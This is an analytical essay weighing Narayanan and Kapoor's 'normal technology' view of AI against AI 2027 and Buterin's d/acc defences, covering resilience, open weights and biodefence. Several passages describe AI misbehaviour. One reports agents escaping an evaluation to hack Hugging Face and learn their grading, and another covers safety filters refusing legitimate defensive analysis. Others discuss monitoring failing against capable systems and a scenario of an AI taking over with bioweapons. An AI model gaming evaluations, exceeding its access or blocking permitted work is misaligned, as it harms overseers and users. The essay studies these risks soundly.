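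The AI Futures Project says that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters of AI, although the most aggressive ones will determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but the critics cite findings that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and that adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures measure how many people used AI, not how much they relied on it, a distinction Narayanan and Kapoor had already drawn using working hours. The critics' stronger argument is that the important adopters in *AI 2027* are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories are lightly regulated and skilled at using AI, so little prevents them from using a new model for AI research at once. Narayanan and Kapoor promised a later essay on the speed of diffusion. They had excluded military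 AI from their original analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper study.

The AI Futures Project treats the speed limits as features of present systems. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so driving does not require decades of data. Self-driving cars have taken so long because current AI learns less from each example than people do, and the project sees no reason for that to last. It accepts that progress will be continuous but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Everest. Narayanan and Kapoor answer by pointing to external limits, and in 2025 they judged that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. The point about external limits works against the claim that better learning would speed up everything, since a drug trial would still take time. It works less well against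 a system that needs only computers and an internet connection to do harm.

The two sides differ most sharply on whether AI could far surpass people. The critics compare doubts about "superintelligence" to arguing that no machine can be larger than a human because size is hard to define. They see no reason for forecasting or persuasion to reach their limits at the human level, given how often exceptional people have surpassed earlier ones. A reader who otherwise sided with the critics objected that athletes' records improve by ever smaller margins, which fits a ceiling near the present level. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never tied human ability to biology. They argued that people improve as their tools do, AI included, and that forecasting does not benefit from enormous amounts of computation as chess does. Their argument is reasonable for forecasting, but to rule out a takeover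 it would also have to hold for hacking, deception and weapons design.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control measures such as auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level. In one branch of its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But it thinks such measures would fail against a much more capable adversary, just as a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies use computer security but also try to make sure that their own employees are not working for the enemy, which is closer to alignment. If the AI systems on both sides of a conflict were misaligned, it adds, using one to defend against the other would offer no protection. Control without alignment is therefore a sound plan only below some level of capability,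 and neither side can say what that level is.

The critics also deny that speculative risks form a separate category. Forecasters disagree widely even about nuclear war, which is supposedly not a speculative risk. Forecasts on the site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 had a lower quartile of 16 percent and an upper quartile of 40 percent. Unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could be decisive there too. The critics recall that on March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between people who extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and "base-raters", who thought that most of the world rarely changes quickly. The base-raters took the lack of proof of a pandemic as reassurance. COVID-19 is an example chosen after the fact, as the critics partly acknowledge by mentioning the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. But their conclusion that people who are very unsure whether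 something is safe should not act as if it were doesn't depend on that example.

Finally, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, objects to putting off preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's but decline to predict what follows it, since people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have predicted computers. From this analogy, the critics guess that "whatever comes next" might be 50 to 100 years away, and say that even then some work should start early. Doctors who overprescribed antibiotics decades ago, for example, left later patients with infections that few drugs can treat. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that detailed scenarios are useful only to people who already share the critics' worldview. When the critics ask them what 2027 will look like, they say it will look much like 2025. That explains why they offer no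 timetable, but a long time to prepare would be most valuable for a failure that nobody could repair afterwards.

Even so, the AI Futures Project considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". Both sides support transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

### The median and the tail

Narayanan and Kapoor claim to describe only the median outcome. Even if they are right about it, the objection concerns unlikely outcomes. Unlikely failures can still justify precautions, just as a homeowner has reason to buy a smoke alarm even though the house will probably never burn down.

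Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their view, like that of *AI 2027*, is a tightly connected set of assumptions, so if it is wrong, it is more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". This candid admission weakens their reply, because if they are wrong about one of the speed limits, the ceiling on ability or the ease of control, they are probably wrong about all three. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that their view is correct and irrecoverable failure is impossible, and a 10 percent chance that it is wrong and such a failure has a one in five chance of happening. The overall risk is then 2 percent, the same as the early estimate for YR4.

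Narayanan and Kapoor would object to those inputs, and they have good reason to be wary of conclusions drawn from expected-loss calculations. AI as Normal Technology compares such calculations to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny probability decisive. But a small risk can deserve attention without an infinite penalty. Applied to a population of eight billion, the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent gives an expected loss of about 30 million lives. Someone who thinks that figure is ten times too high can still find the danger worth some expense.

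Their account of the median outcome is still useful for most of what governments do about AI, such as preparing for changes in employment or regulating hospitals and banks. Their advice to prefer policies that help under many assumptions is also sound, and is probably the best available response to numbers nobody can trust. It gives less guidance when different assumptions call for opposite policies, as with the open release of a very capable model. The median isn't enough to decide such cases, and they would need some view of how bad the tail outcomes are.

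### Attackers do not wait for adoption

In the essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves limited the speed argument by pointing out that attackers can do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI. They base their view of misuse instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance). They present the two arguments as separate and say they had made both all along. Even so, the 40 years that electrification took are no reassurance about a terrorist with a capable model.

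Slow diffusion can make misuse worse, because the organizations defending against attacks adopt AI more slowly than the attackers do. A hospital that wants to use AI to find the holes in its network has to secure funding, choose a supplier, test the tool and train its staff, while an attacker can start right away. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk, and under their own theory such institutions would adopt new tools slowly.

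Part of the speed argument still holds for biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill that is hard to get from a text. These physical requirements slow attackers, so the argument about real-world learning applies to them as well as to everyone else. Software attacks involve fewer such steps, but it would also be harder to kill everyone by attacking only computers.

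Emphasizing human control helps least against a permanent seizure of power, because least privilege and monitoring, like alignment in the narrow sense, keep an AI system obedient to its operator, who may be a would-be dictator. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about mass surveillance and authoritarianism, and consider these more important than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. But they think such risks are unlikely to be existential, though their essay leaves out the military.

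### Dangers before deployment

The reply also depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. If a system could do serious harm while its makers were still testing it, regulators, insurers, customers and courts would all act too late.

Something similar has since happened on a survivable scale. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. They present the essay as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

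The thesis that risk comes from deployment would still hold if a test with working tools and a route to the internet counted as deployment, but it would no longer be very reassuring. Product development, purchasing and regulation take years before an invention is used in a hospital, while a laboratory may only have to change a configuration file to run its own test. The same applies when a laboratory uses its newest model for research, which the AI Futures Project expects to be the most consequential form of adoption.

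The distinction between capability and power holds up better here than the distinction between development and deployment. A model with no network access, no credentials and no one to persuade can do little harm, however capable it is, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage only after reaching the internet. Least privilege and monitoring are therefore sensible protections during testing too. But in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces, supported by regulation, to drive most of the improvement in control, and customers cannot refuse to buy a system that has not been released. Before release, either the developer has to impose the limits voluntarily or an outside authority has to require them.

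## The reply that resilience already includes prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor have a second reply, which does not depend on fast failure being implausible. The irrecoverability objection is aimed at strategies that begin after harm has occurred, and they say theirs begins earlier. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, resilience consists of actions people take before harm occurs, so that they can limit the damage when it does. On this view, a government that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders is practising resilience, even if the screening prevents every attack.

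### Four ways to govern a new technology

The framework comes from Marchant and Stevens (2017), two legal scholars at Arizona State University. In *Resilience*, they sort approaches to a new technology by whether each one operates before or after harm occurs, and whether it tends to permit or restrict the technology.

Risk analysis and precaution are the two approaches that apply before harm occurs. Risk analysis means estimating a danger from scientific evidence and reducing it to an acceptable level, as regulators do with a new chemical they can test on cells and animals. Precaution means holding a technology back until someone shows that it is safe. Marchant and Stevens would apply precaution to experiments that make the H5N1 influenza virus more contagious, allowing them only under the strictest safeguards, if at all.

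The other two, liability and resilience, apply after harm has occurred. Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it, which encourages care but fails when nobody can prove the cause. Someone with lung damage from carbon nanotubes might not know which of many manufacturers to sue, and the damage could take decades to appear. Resilience is a system's capacity to recover after harm. When a storm hits a resilient electricity network, fewer homes lose power, and the company quickly reconnects those that do.

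Resilience in this sense still takes planning. Marchant and Stevens include in it stockpiled medicine, backup safety systems, the authority to recall a product, and kill switches. People must prepare these in advance but use them only when something has gone wrong. Marchant and Stevens note that Japan's nuclear industry apparently never stockpiled robots that could enter highly radioactive areas, for fear that owning them would suggest to the public that an accident was possible.

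Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that estimating risks before deployment works poorly for AI, but they define resilience more broadly. Marchant and Stevens leave lowering the likelihood of harm to risk analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish harms from shocks, which are sudden changes that may or may not lead to harm, and they want resilience to reduce the chance that a shock causes harm. For example, if thieves steal the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, the theft is a shock. Vaccines and clean indoor air would make an attack less severe, and suppliers who refuse suspicious orders would make one less likely. The broader definition therefore includes hardening and a good deal of prevention, along with containment and recovery.

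### Four kinds of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor divide their recommended measures into four categories and expect three of them to help no matter what AI turns out to be.

| Category | Examples | Effect if a superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | Still helps |
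| Defending against particular dangers | Early warning systems, incentives for defenders to use AI, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
| Spreading AI and authority over it | Open model releases, competition among developers, AI tools for defenders, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

The measures in the last row follow from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that, if AI is normal technology, the main threats come from people who use it for their own ends, and concentrated power makes those threats worse. Wide access to AI lets an understaffed hospital or a volunteer software project search its own systems for flaws. Having several regulators also helps because, Marchant and Stevens argue, semi-independent bodies can react to a mishap faster than a single authority. Narayanan and Kapoor would ideally have the regulators compete.

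The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for wide access. According to *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development*, Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but safety filters blocked every query because they treated the evidence as a live attack. The investigators completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), which they ran on the company's own infrastructure. *When guardrails go wrong* cites the case as a clear example of open models improving cybersecurity.

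The episode shows that refusals can leave defenders without a model's help. But developers could also have given vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic now does for some partners, according to Times Higher Education's *Moats are still shallow stakes are much higher*. This works only for defenders who arrange access before an attack, so open models still have an advantage for everyone else. Times Higher Education also describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories warned Washington against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Many of these companies have a commercial stake in whether open-weight models are restricted, so who signed is weak evidence either way.

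Because openness could make a superintelligence harder to contain, Narayanan and Kapoor add the condition that governments stay ready to change course if the trajectory of AI changes. A government's decision to allow open weights could also make some irrecoverable failures less likely and others more likely. Wide access makes it harder for a small group to seize power permanently, because its opponents have comparable tools. But it also gives capable models to more people who might want to build a weapon, such as an engineered plague, and gives a misaligned system more places to run.

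### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is the more fragile strategy because it depends entirely on capable models staying scarce. A single theft of weights or a discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly end that scarcity.

Scarcity erodes even without such a shock, because better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training, and malicious developers can ignore licensing rules. Inspectors might monitor a few enormous data centres, but they could hardly monitor every building that held a modest number of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls on AI to keep growing and then to spread to whatever powerful digital technology comes next, whereas governments did not have to rebuild their nuclear controls every few years.

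They also expect more damage when the controls fail, because a society that has relied on keeping models scarce will have neglected its other defences. That society may understand the models less well, since only researchers at a few companies would have had the deep access that safety research requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor's least familiar argument is that some product design choices made for safety could help give AI systems the kind of power that people fear in a superintelligence. A developer that does not trust its users may let the model decide which requests are safe, and then show it each user's search history so that it can better judge their intentions. The system then has more autonomy and more private data than an ordinary tool needs.

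The argument from erosion is strong against any plan to keep AI scarce forever, but weaker against a temporary restriction. A delay of a few months is useful if hospitals spend it patching their software. The prediction of greater damage also assumes that governments will neglect other defences while the restriction lasts. They may well do so, but they could also use that time to prepare for the restriction to fail.

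Distributed defences are also not always stronger than a chokepoint, because the arrangement of defences matters as much as how many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five safeguards independently stops 80 percent of attempts. If an attacker has to get past all five, about 3 attempts in 10,000 succeed. But if the safeguards are five DNA suppliers screening their own orders, an attacker who tries all five needs only one to make a mistake, and succeeds about two times in three.

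### Derek Thompson's challenge

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* what would happen if the normal-technology view were wrong. He called the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI, and thought it fitted the economic evidence. He added his own precedents for many of the things people fear. Railways produced bubbles, American meatpacking and coal mining were dangerously chaotic before regulation caught up, and locks and lockpicks improved together without destroying the world. But cars, he noted, never turned themselves into fighter jets. If AI systems began to build better AI systems, Thompson wrote, they could rapidly develop capabilities that strained laws and governments.

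Narayanan and Kapoor replied later that month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took Thompson to be defending "extraordinary" regulations that would stop companies from selling products judged too dangerous, though they found him vague about the details. They proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts activity because of anticipated harms, before anyone has demonstrated them.
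- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal democratic processes, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but each mark it has raises the standard of justification. Narayanan and Kapoor recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. It would have burdened publishers who had no part in any bombing, though it followed the ordinary legislative process. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

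Narayanan and Kapoor accept more restriction than their opposition to nonproliferation might suggest. When there were rumours of an executive order under which AI companies would volunteer their models for evaluation before deployment, they placed this low on their scale and said that, if done well, it could give defenders more time to prepare. They called American export controls on chips a modest intervention, but doubted that the controls could keep dangerous capabilities scarce for more than a few months. They also conceded that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They most firmly oppose licensing regimes and restrictions on open-weight models, and they want anyone who favours extraordinary measures to say where those measures would end.

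The three marks are a sensible way to measure how much an intervention reduces liberty and accountability. But none of them measures whether the harm could be repaired, which is the concern behind the irrecoverability objection. A rule against a nuisance and a rule against extinction could score the same. Irreversibility could still help justify a rule, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how much weight it should have.

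### Does the wide definition answer the objection?

Marchant and Stevens write that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible, and their influenza example is such a case. They placed AI under resilience because in 2017 they considered the danger of a destructive superintelligence too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the technology's benefits. They recommended monitoring for real dangers and building in kill switches, though they acknowledged that a superintelligent system might resist being switched off.

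By that reasoning, AI would call for more precaution if the danger came to look near and irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor have adopted a scheme that makes an exception for the failures their critics fear. The ASU College of Law, where Marchant and Stevens worked, cautioned in its summary of their article that resilience measures "cannot and should not replace" risk analysis and precaution entirely. *Re-Imagining Risk*, a study of pesticides, industrial safety and synthetic biology, also distinguishes prevention from resilience. It defines prevention as avoiding a risk altogether and resilience as building the capacity to respond to whatever happens, and it recommends both.

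Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use "resilience" inconsistently. In their reply to Thompson, they define it as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, and they emphasize response and recovery. But some measures they recommend there, such as tracking access to dangerous materials, would work by preventing an attack.

Defining resilience to include prevention answers the objection as critics usually word it, because a strategy that includes screening, monitoring and secure software does not depend on survivors learning from a disaster. But advocates who use this definition concede the critics' main point, since only prevention, hardening and containment can help against a failure with no survivors. Using the word "resilience" for both these measures and recovery makes it easy to credit the strategy with an ability to recover that it has only after survivable harms.

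Narayanan and Kapoor still make a substantive claim, that the best place to prevent catastrophe is usually downstream of the model. This is plausible for engineered plagues, since an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment from somewhere. They extend the claim to misaligned AI, arguing that hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity would protect against a hostile system as well as a hostile person. That is probably true if the system has roughly human abilities, but for a far more capable system the argument depends on their earlier reply that no such system is coming.

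A more recent case for resilience avoids this difficulty by concentrating on smaller disasters. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organization RAND, expects AI accidents to become common because complicated, tightly connected systems fail in ways that nobody foresees. He argues that a country that loses the race to develop advanced AI could still overtake the winner if accidents did it less harm over the following years. He bases this on scenarios between radical abundance and human extinction. It is a good argument for resilience as ordinary policy, but it depends on countries' gains and losses adding up over many years, and an irrecoverable failure would prevent that.

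### Changing course after an open release

Narayanan and Kapoor's condition that governments stay ready to change course is hardest to meet for open models. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, and regulators can order a dangerous drug off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they explain that advocates of nonproliferation want to prohibit open-weight models because nobody can control their further spread.

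Marchant and Stevens describe a similar problem with genetically modified crops. Once the United States Department of Agriculture approves a crop for sale, it loses its authority over that crop, even if problems appear later. They suspect this makes the department too cautious before approval, and recommend giving agencies stronger powers afterward. Once a model's weights are published, no law could completely restore control over them. The same reasoning then supports more scrutiny before release for such a model than for one available only through a company's own interface.

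A government can still stop the next release and discourage businesses from using models that are already public. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* quotes the commentator Dean Ball's prediction that the Trump administration will try to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. That risk might change which models a bank installs, but it would do little to deter a terrorist with a copy on a laptop.

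Readiness to change course therefore makes sense for a series of releases, if each model is only a little more capable than the last and someone can tell when the next one would be too dangerous. That judgment has to be made before the model is published, so predeployment evaluation, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a voluntary form, matters more to their strategy than its place on their scale of interventions suggests. Their trigger, a change in the trajectory of AI, is too vague for an official to know when to act.

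Government is also slow. According to Marchant and Stevens, many major American regulations take six to eight years to complete, and revising them can take as long. One of their remedies is a backup regulation that takes effect automatically. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, a region that misses its air quality standards faces stricter requirements. Legislators could write a similar rule for open models, but it would have to take effect on evidence of a dangerous capability, before any harm occurred. That would again require predicting risk, which resilience was supposed to make less necessary.

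### Depending on capable government

Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers to prefer robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They acknowledge that spreading AI widely does not fully meet this standard. Their other measures handle uncertainty about AI well, but depend on an assumption about government.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Thompson makes that assumption look doubtful. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and officials to run warning systems and pass information to hospitals and utilities. Narayanan and Kapoor write that vetoes and procedures accumulated over decades have hampered the American government, and that its record on resilience is underwhelming. They agree with people who fear superintelligence on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, but even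 there they had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. On cyber risks, the best they could cite was a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination.

They suspect that this weakness is why governments find restrictions tempting. A president can impose some of them alone, and the burden falls mainly on AI companies. They propose improving ordinary policymaking, which would help with every later technology too. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but it doesn't ensure that the defences will be ready before the danger. Nonproliferation also needs capable government, and keeping AI scarce worldwide would take unusual international cooperation. But a government could impose a short domestic delay much more easily than it could repair the security of every school and hospital.

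A resilience policy that nobody carries out does little direct harm, so it may count as robust in a narrow sense. The harm comes if a government rejects restrictions because it expects resilience to replace them, and then fails to build that resilience. A more robust plan would remove restrictions only once defences work, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly put the burden of justification on those who want to impose restrictions.

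Jackson points out that companies, cities and states can also build resilience, which partly makes up for a weak national government. A hospital can secure its own records without waiting for Congress. But one careful DNA supplier cannot stop a customer from ordering elsewhere, and with dangers that might allow no recovery, the outcome often depends on the least careful participant.

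## Hardening and recovery in the d/acc programme

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly recommend kinds of policy and leave the details to governments. Buterin names particular technologies, so a reader can check whether each would still help if nobody could rebuild afterwards, and most would. The programme's weak point is that its defences work best when the defenders have technology comparable to the attacker's, and Buterin himself wrote in 2023 that these defences did not yet address superintelligent AI.

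### Four kinds of defence

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin divides defence into the world of atoms and the world of bits. Defence in the world of atoms includes large-scale physical defence and defence against germs. He divides defence in the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where everyone can see who did wrong, such as a break-in to a digital wallet. Information defence covers cases where people disagree more, such as which posts are misleading.

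In physical defence, Vitalik Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile interceptors. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so he wants tools that let people live without long supply chains. His example of resilient infrastructure is the satellite service Starlink, which kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion. He also counts self-sufficient settlements on other planets as physical defence.

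Buterin's model for biological defence is the nineteenth-century water engineering that defeated cholera. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, applies the same idea to air. It has paid for research on far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light inactivates airborne germs, and for filters, cheap tests, masks and vaccines, on condition that the work is open source. Buterin wants people to be able to make a vaccine or nasal spray locally within a month of a pandemic's start, while clean air slows the spread.

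For cyber defence he recommends separate security chips in phones, browsers that isolate each application, and hardware keys to replace passwords. He is more hopeful about this field than its reputation suggests, because most cryptocurrency has stayed safe for over a decade even though anyone who broke into the right wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars. His favourite tool for information defence is Community Notes, which corrects social media posts with notes that users from across the political spectrum have approved. He concedes that he is "shoehorning" some of these tools into the category, since they help well-meaning people agree and do not protect them from anyone.

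Buterin prefers such defences partly for political reasons. He argues that Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons because its mountains make it hard to invade. Similarly, a country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and one with secure computers has less reason to spy on its citizens to find hackers.

In *d/acc* (2025), written about a year later, he imagines the biological defences working together in 2042. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases of a new virus. Scientists sequenced it the day before, and pocket air testers can already download an update to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing at first, because filters and ventilation already clean the air around them.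 Two months later the outbreak is over, because enough people, about 60 percent, put on a mask when a tester beeped and stayed home when they tested positive.

The defences in this story were in place first, and nobody rebuilds anything. A Big Think explainer on d/acc likewise says that biosurveillance should be working before the tools for engineering pathogens become cheap and widespread.

### Which measures depend on recovery

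The table sorts Buterin's measures by their main function, using the distinctions from the example of a city and its fires. The sorting is not Buterin's own, and it is approximate because a measure can serve more than one function. *Resilience for a Digital Age* (2025), a law article on digital threats, notes that preparation, such as keeping low-tech backups, also helps people withstand a disruption.

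| Domain | Measure | Main function | Useful if recovery is impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Missile defences | Containment | Yes |
| Physical | Satellite internet and other robust infrastructure | Hardening | Yes |
| Physical | Tools for living without long supply chains | Containment and recovery | Partly, by keeping people alive during the disruption |
| Physical | Self-sufficient settlements off Earth | Recovery | Only if the attacker cannot reach them |
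| Biological | Filters, ventilation and far-UVC lamps | Hardening | Yes |
| Biological | Wastewater monitoring, air testers and rapid tests | Containment | Yes |
| Biological | Masks | Containment | Yes |
| Biological | Fast, locally made vaccines | Containment and hardening | Yes, if they arrive in time |
| Biological | Treatments for lasting illness | Recovery | No |
| Cyber | Security chips, hardened operating systems, hardware keys | Hardening | Yes |
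| Cyber | Isolating applications from one another | Containment | Yes |
| Cyber | Finding bugs, or proving their absence, before release | Hardening | Yes |
| Cyber | Blockchains and other systems with no central operator | Hardening | Yes |
| Cyber | Wallets that trusted contacts can restore | Recovery | No |
| Information | Scam warnings and personal AI assistants | Hardening | Yes |
| Information | Community Notes and prediction markets | Containment | Yes, if people act on them |
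| AI itself | AI tools that people steer closely, in place of autonomous agents | Prevention | Yes |
| AI itself | Liability rules and the soft pause, an emergency cut in computing power | Prevention | Yes |

Only a few measures depend on survivors to rebuild. Among these, the settlements are meant to ensure that there are survivors. They might save humanity from a plague on Earth, but Buterin writes that "even Mars may not be safe" from a hostile superintelligence. A "yes" in the last column means only that a measure takes effect before or during the attack. Most criticism of d/acc is about whether the measures are strong enough, which the column does not show.

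A simple product shows why the distinction matters:

Expected loss = chance of a shock × chance that it does harm × severity × duration

Suppose a shock has a 10 percent chance of happening and a 50 percent chance of doing harm if it does, and that the harm would cost a fifth of the world's output each year for five years. With these invented numbers, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.05, or 5 percent of one year's output. Prevention lowers the first factor, hardening lowers the second and third, and recovery lowers only the last. A government could halve the expected loss by halving the chance of harm or by rebuilding twice as fast, and would sensibly choose whichever was cheaper.

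The loss from an irrecoverable failure lasts as long as humanity would otherwise have kept its prospects, and rebuilding cannot shorten it. Halving the chance of such a failure still halves the expected loss. Spending on hardening therefore helps against both recoverable and irrecoverable disasters, while spending on recovery helps only against recoverable ones.

The factors also affect one another in ways that favour hardening. Filters that left enough survivors to rebuild after a plague would reduce both the severity and the duration. Attackers who expect to fail may not try, which would lower the first factor.

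### When an outbreak dies out

Defences against disease can reduce harm by a larger proportion than they reduce transmission, because an epidemic grows only if each carrier infects more than one other person on average. Suppose each carrier of a new pathogen would infect three others. If clean air halves transmission and masks cut the rest by 40 percent, each carrier infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others. An outbreak that begins with 1,000 people then shrinks by a tenth in each round of infection and reaches about 10,000 people before it dies out. Without the defences, it would triple each round, and the tenth round alone would infect about 59 million.

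With clean air alone, each carrier would infect 1.5 others, and with masks alone 1.8, so the outbreak would keep growing. Using both lowers the figure to 0.9, but if masks cut transmission by 30 percent instead of 40, it would be 1.05 and the outbreak would still grow. Even at 0.9, with five days between rounds of infection, 1,000 cases would take about 11 months to fall below one. For them to vanish in two months, as in Buterin's story, each carrier could infect only about 0.56 others.

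Buterin's estimate is much more ambitious. In *My response to AI 2027* he suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He presents the figures as rough, puts the total at 10 to 20, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. For measles, that is only just true at the top of his range. Textbooks usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a tenfold reduction would leave it spreading. Influenza spreads far less easily, so the measures could fall well short of his estimate and still stop it.

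The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone has the defences. If each of the three reached only half of the people and places where transmission happens, the combined factor would fall from 18 to about 2.9. A pathogen whose carriers each infected three others would then be right at the threshold.

### The attacker's technology and the defender's

Buterin offers these figures as part of his reply to *AI 2027*. In that scenario's darker ending, the United States does not slow down because it wants to beat China, and an AI called Consensus-1 gains control. For about three months it covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed until almost everyone is infected, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few who survive.

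Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI what he calls "godlike" powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it is today. Yet the scenario also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He finds it implausible that, with medicine that advanced, nobody would own a wearable device that could immediately make and inject a remedy for any infection. Filters and sensors would be much easier to make.

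He also doubts that the weapons could spread undetected. PCR tests look for known genetic sequences, but newer methods could routinely sequence whatever is in the air and detect an unfamiliar virus. He thinks this would catch even an attack using several agents that are each harmless until combined.

On his account, the defences don't have to stop the attack completely. An AI that already holds a powerful position has something to lose, so a high chance that its attack would even partly fail might deter it from trying. This is the cleverest part of the reply, because the filters could be much less effective and still be enough. But deterrence works only if the AI prefers its present position to the gamble and expects that waiting won't improve its odds. If its lead is growing, waiting is the obvious strategy, and the defences would have to improve at least as fast as the AI did.

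Buterin says his defences can save more than a small community of enthusiasts only if three conditions hold. Local authorities that a hostile AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must not be able to hack and disable everyone's defences at once. It also must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments build their own systems or all rely on one supplier. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about hacking than most security experts. An attacker who alone had a superhuman bug-finder would find many holes, but if everyone had one, developers would run it before releasing their software and few holes would be left for attackers. Some bugs would remain where programmers misjudged what people wanted or where nobody cared enough to fix them, but he thinks neither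 should apply to the systems that keep people alive. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code. That trend comes from a survey by OpenAI's Deep Research tool and assumes the best available security techniques, so it is weak evidence about security at an ordinary hospital.

His better argument is conditional on the scenario in *AI 2027*, which imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write secure code for a water system, he argues, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. This establishes that secure code would be possible in such a world, but not who would control the copies that could write it.

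To defend against AI persuasion, Buterin wants people to have their own AI that runs on their device and works only for them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an analyst only slightly less capable. He doubts that everyone could have one by 2030. But if all the important decisions fall within one election cycle, as in *AI 2027*, he thinks it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key staff at technology companies.

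### What Buterin concedes about superintelligence

Buterin concedes that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, short of moving their minds into robots. His arguments about filters and vaccines do not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules), though he expects neither to give the AI a sudden clean victory. He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027 and says his case gets stronger the longer it takes. He still wants to slow down superintelligent AI and supports alignment research and transparency rules for AI companies. He writes that defence is unrealistic in precisely those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

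His first essay makes that condition look hard to meet. In it, he called the hope that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check unstable. Even within Ethereum, where people deliberately work against concentration, it took sustained effort to reduce the most popular software's share of the network from above 70 percent to under 45. With AI, he feared that recursive self-improvement would let the strongest system pull ahead, after which nothing could restore the balance. Yet in his 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, he relied on the second-strongest AI to defend everyone else. He doesn't explain there why the old worry no longer applies, though he does describe the size of the gap as something people can influence, and recommends spreading AI capabilities widely to keep it small.

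Vitalik Buterin also argued in 2023 that a balance among superintelligent AIs, even a stable one, might leave people as their pets. His preferred solution was to build AI as a tool that people steer at every step, and later to connect brains to computers directly. These are preventive measures, and they are far more speculative than clean air.

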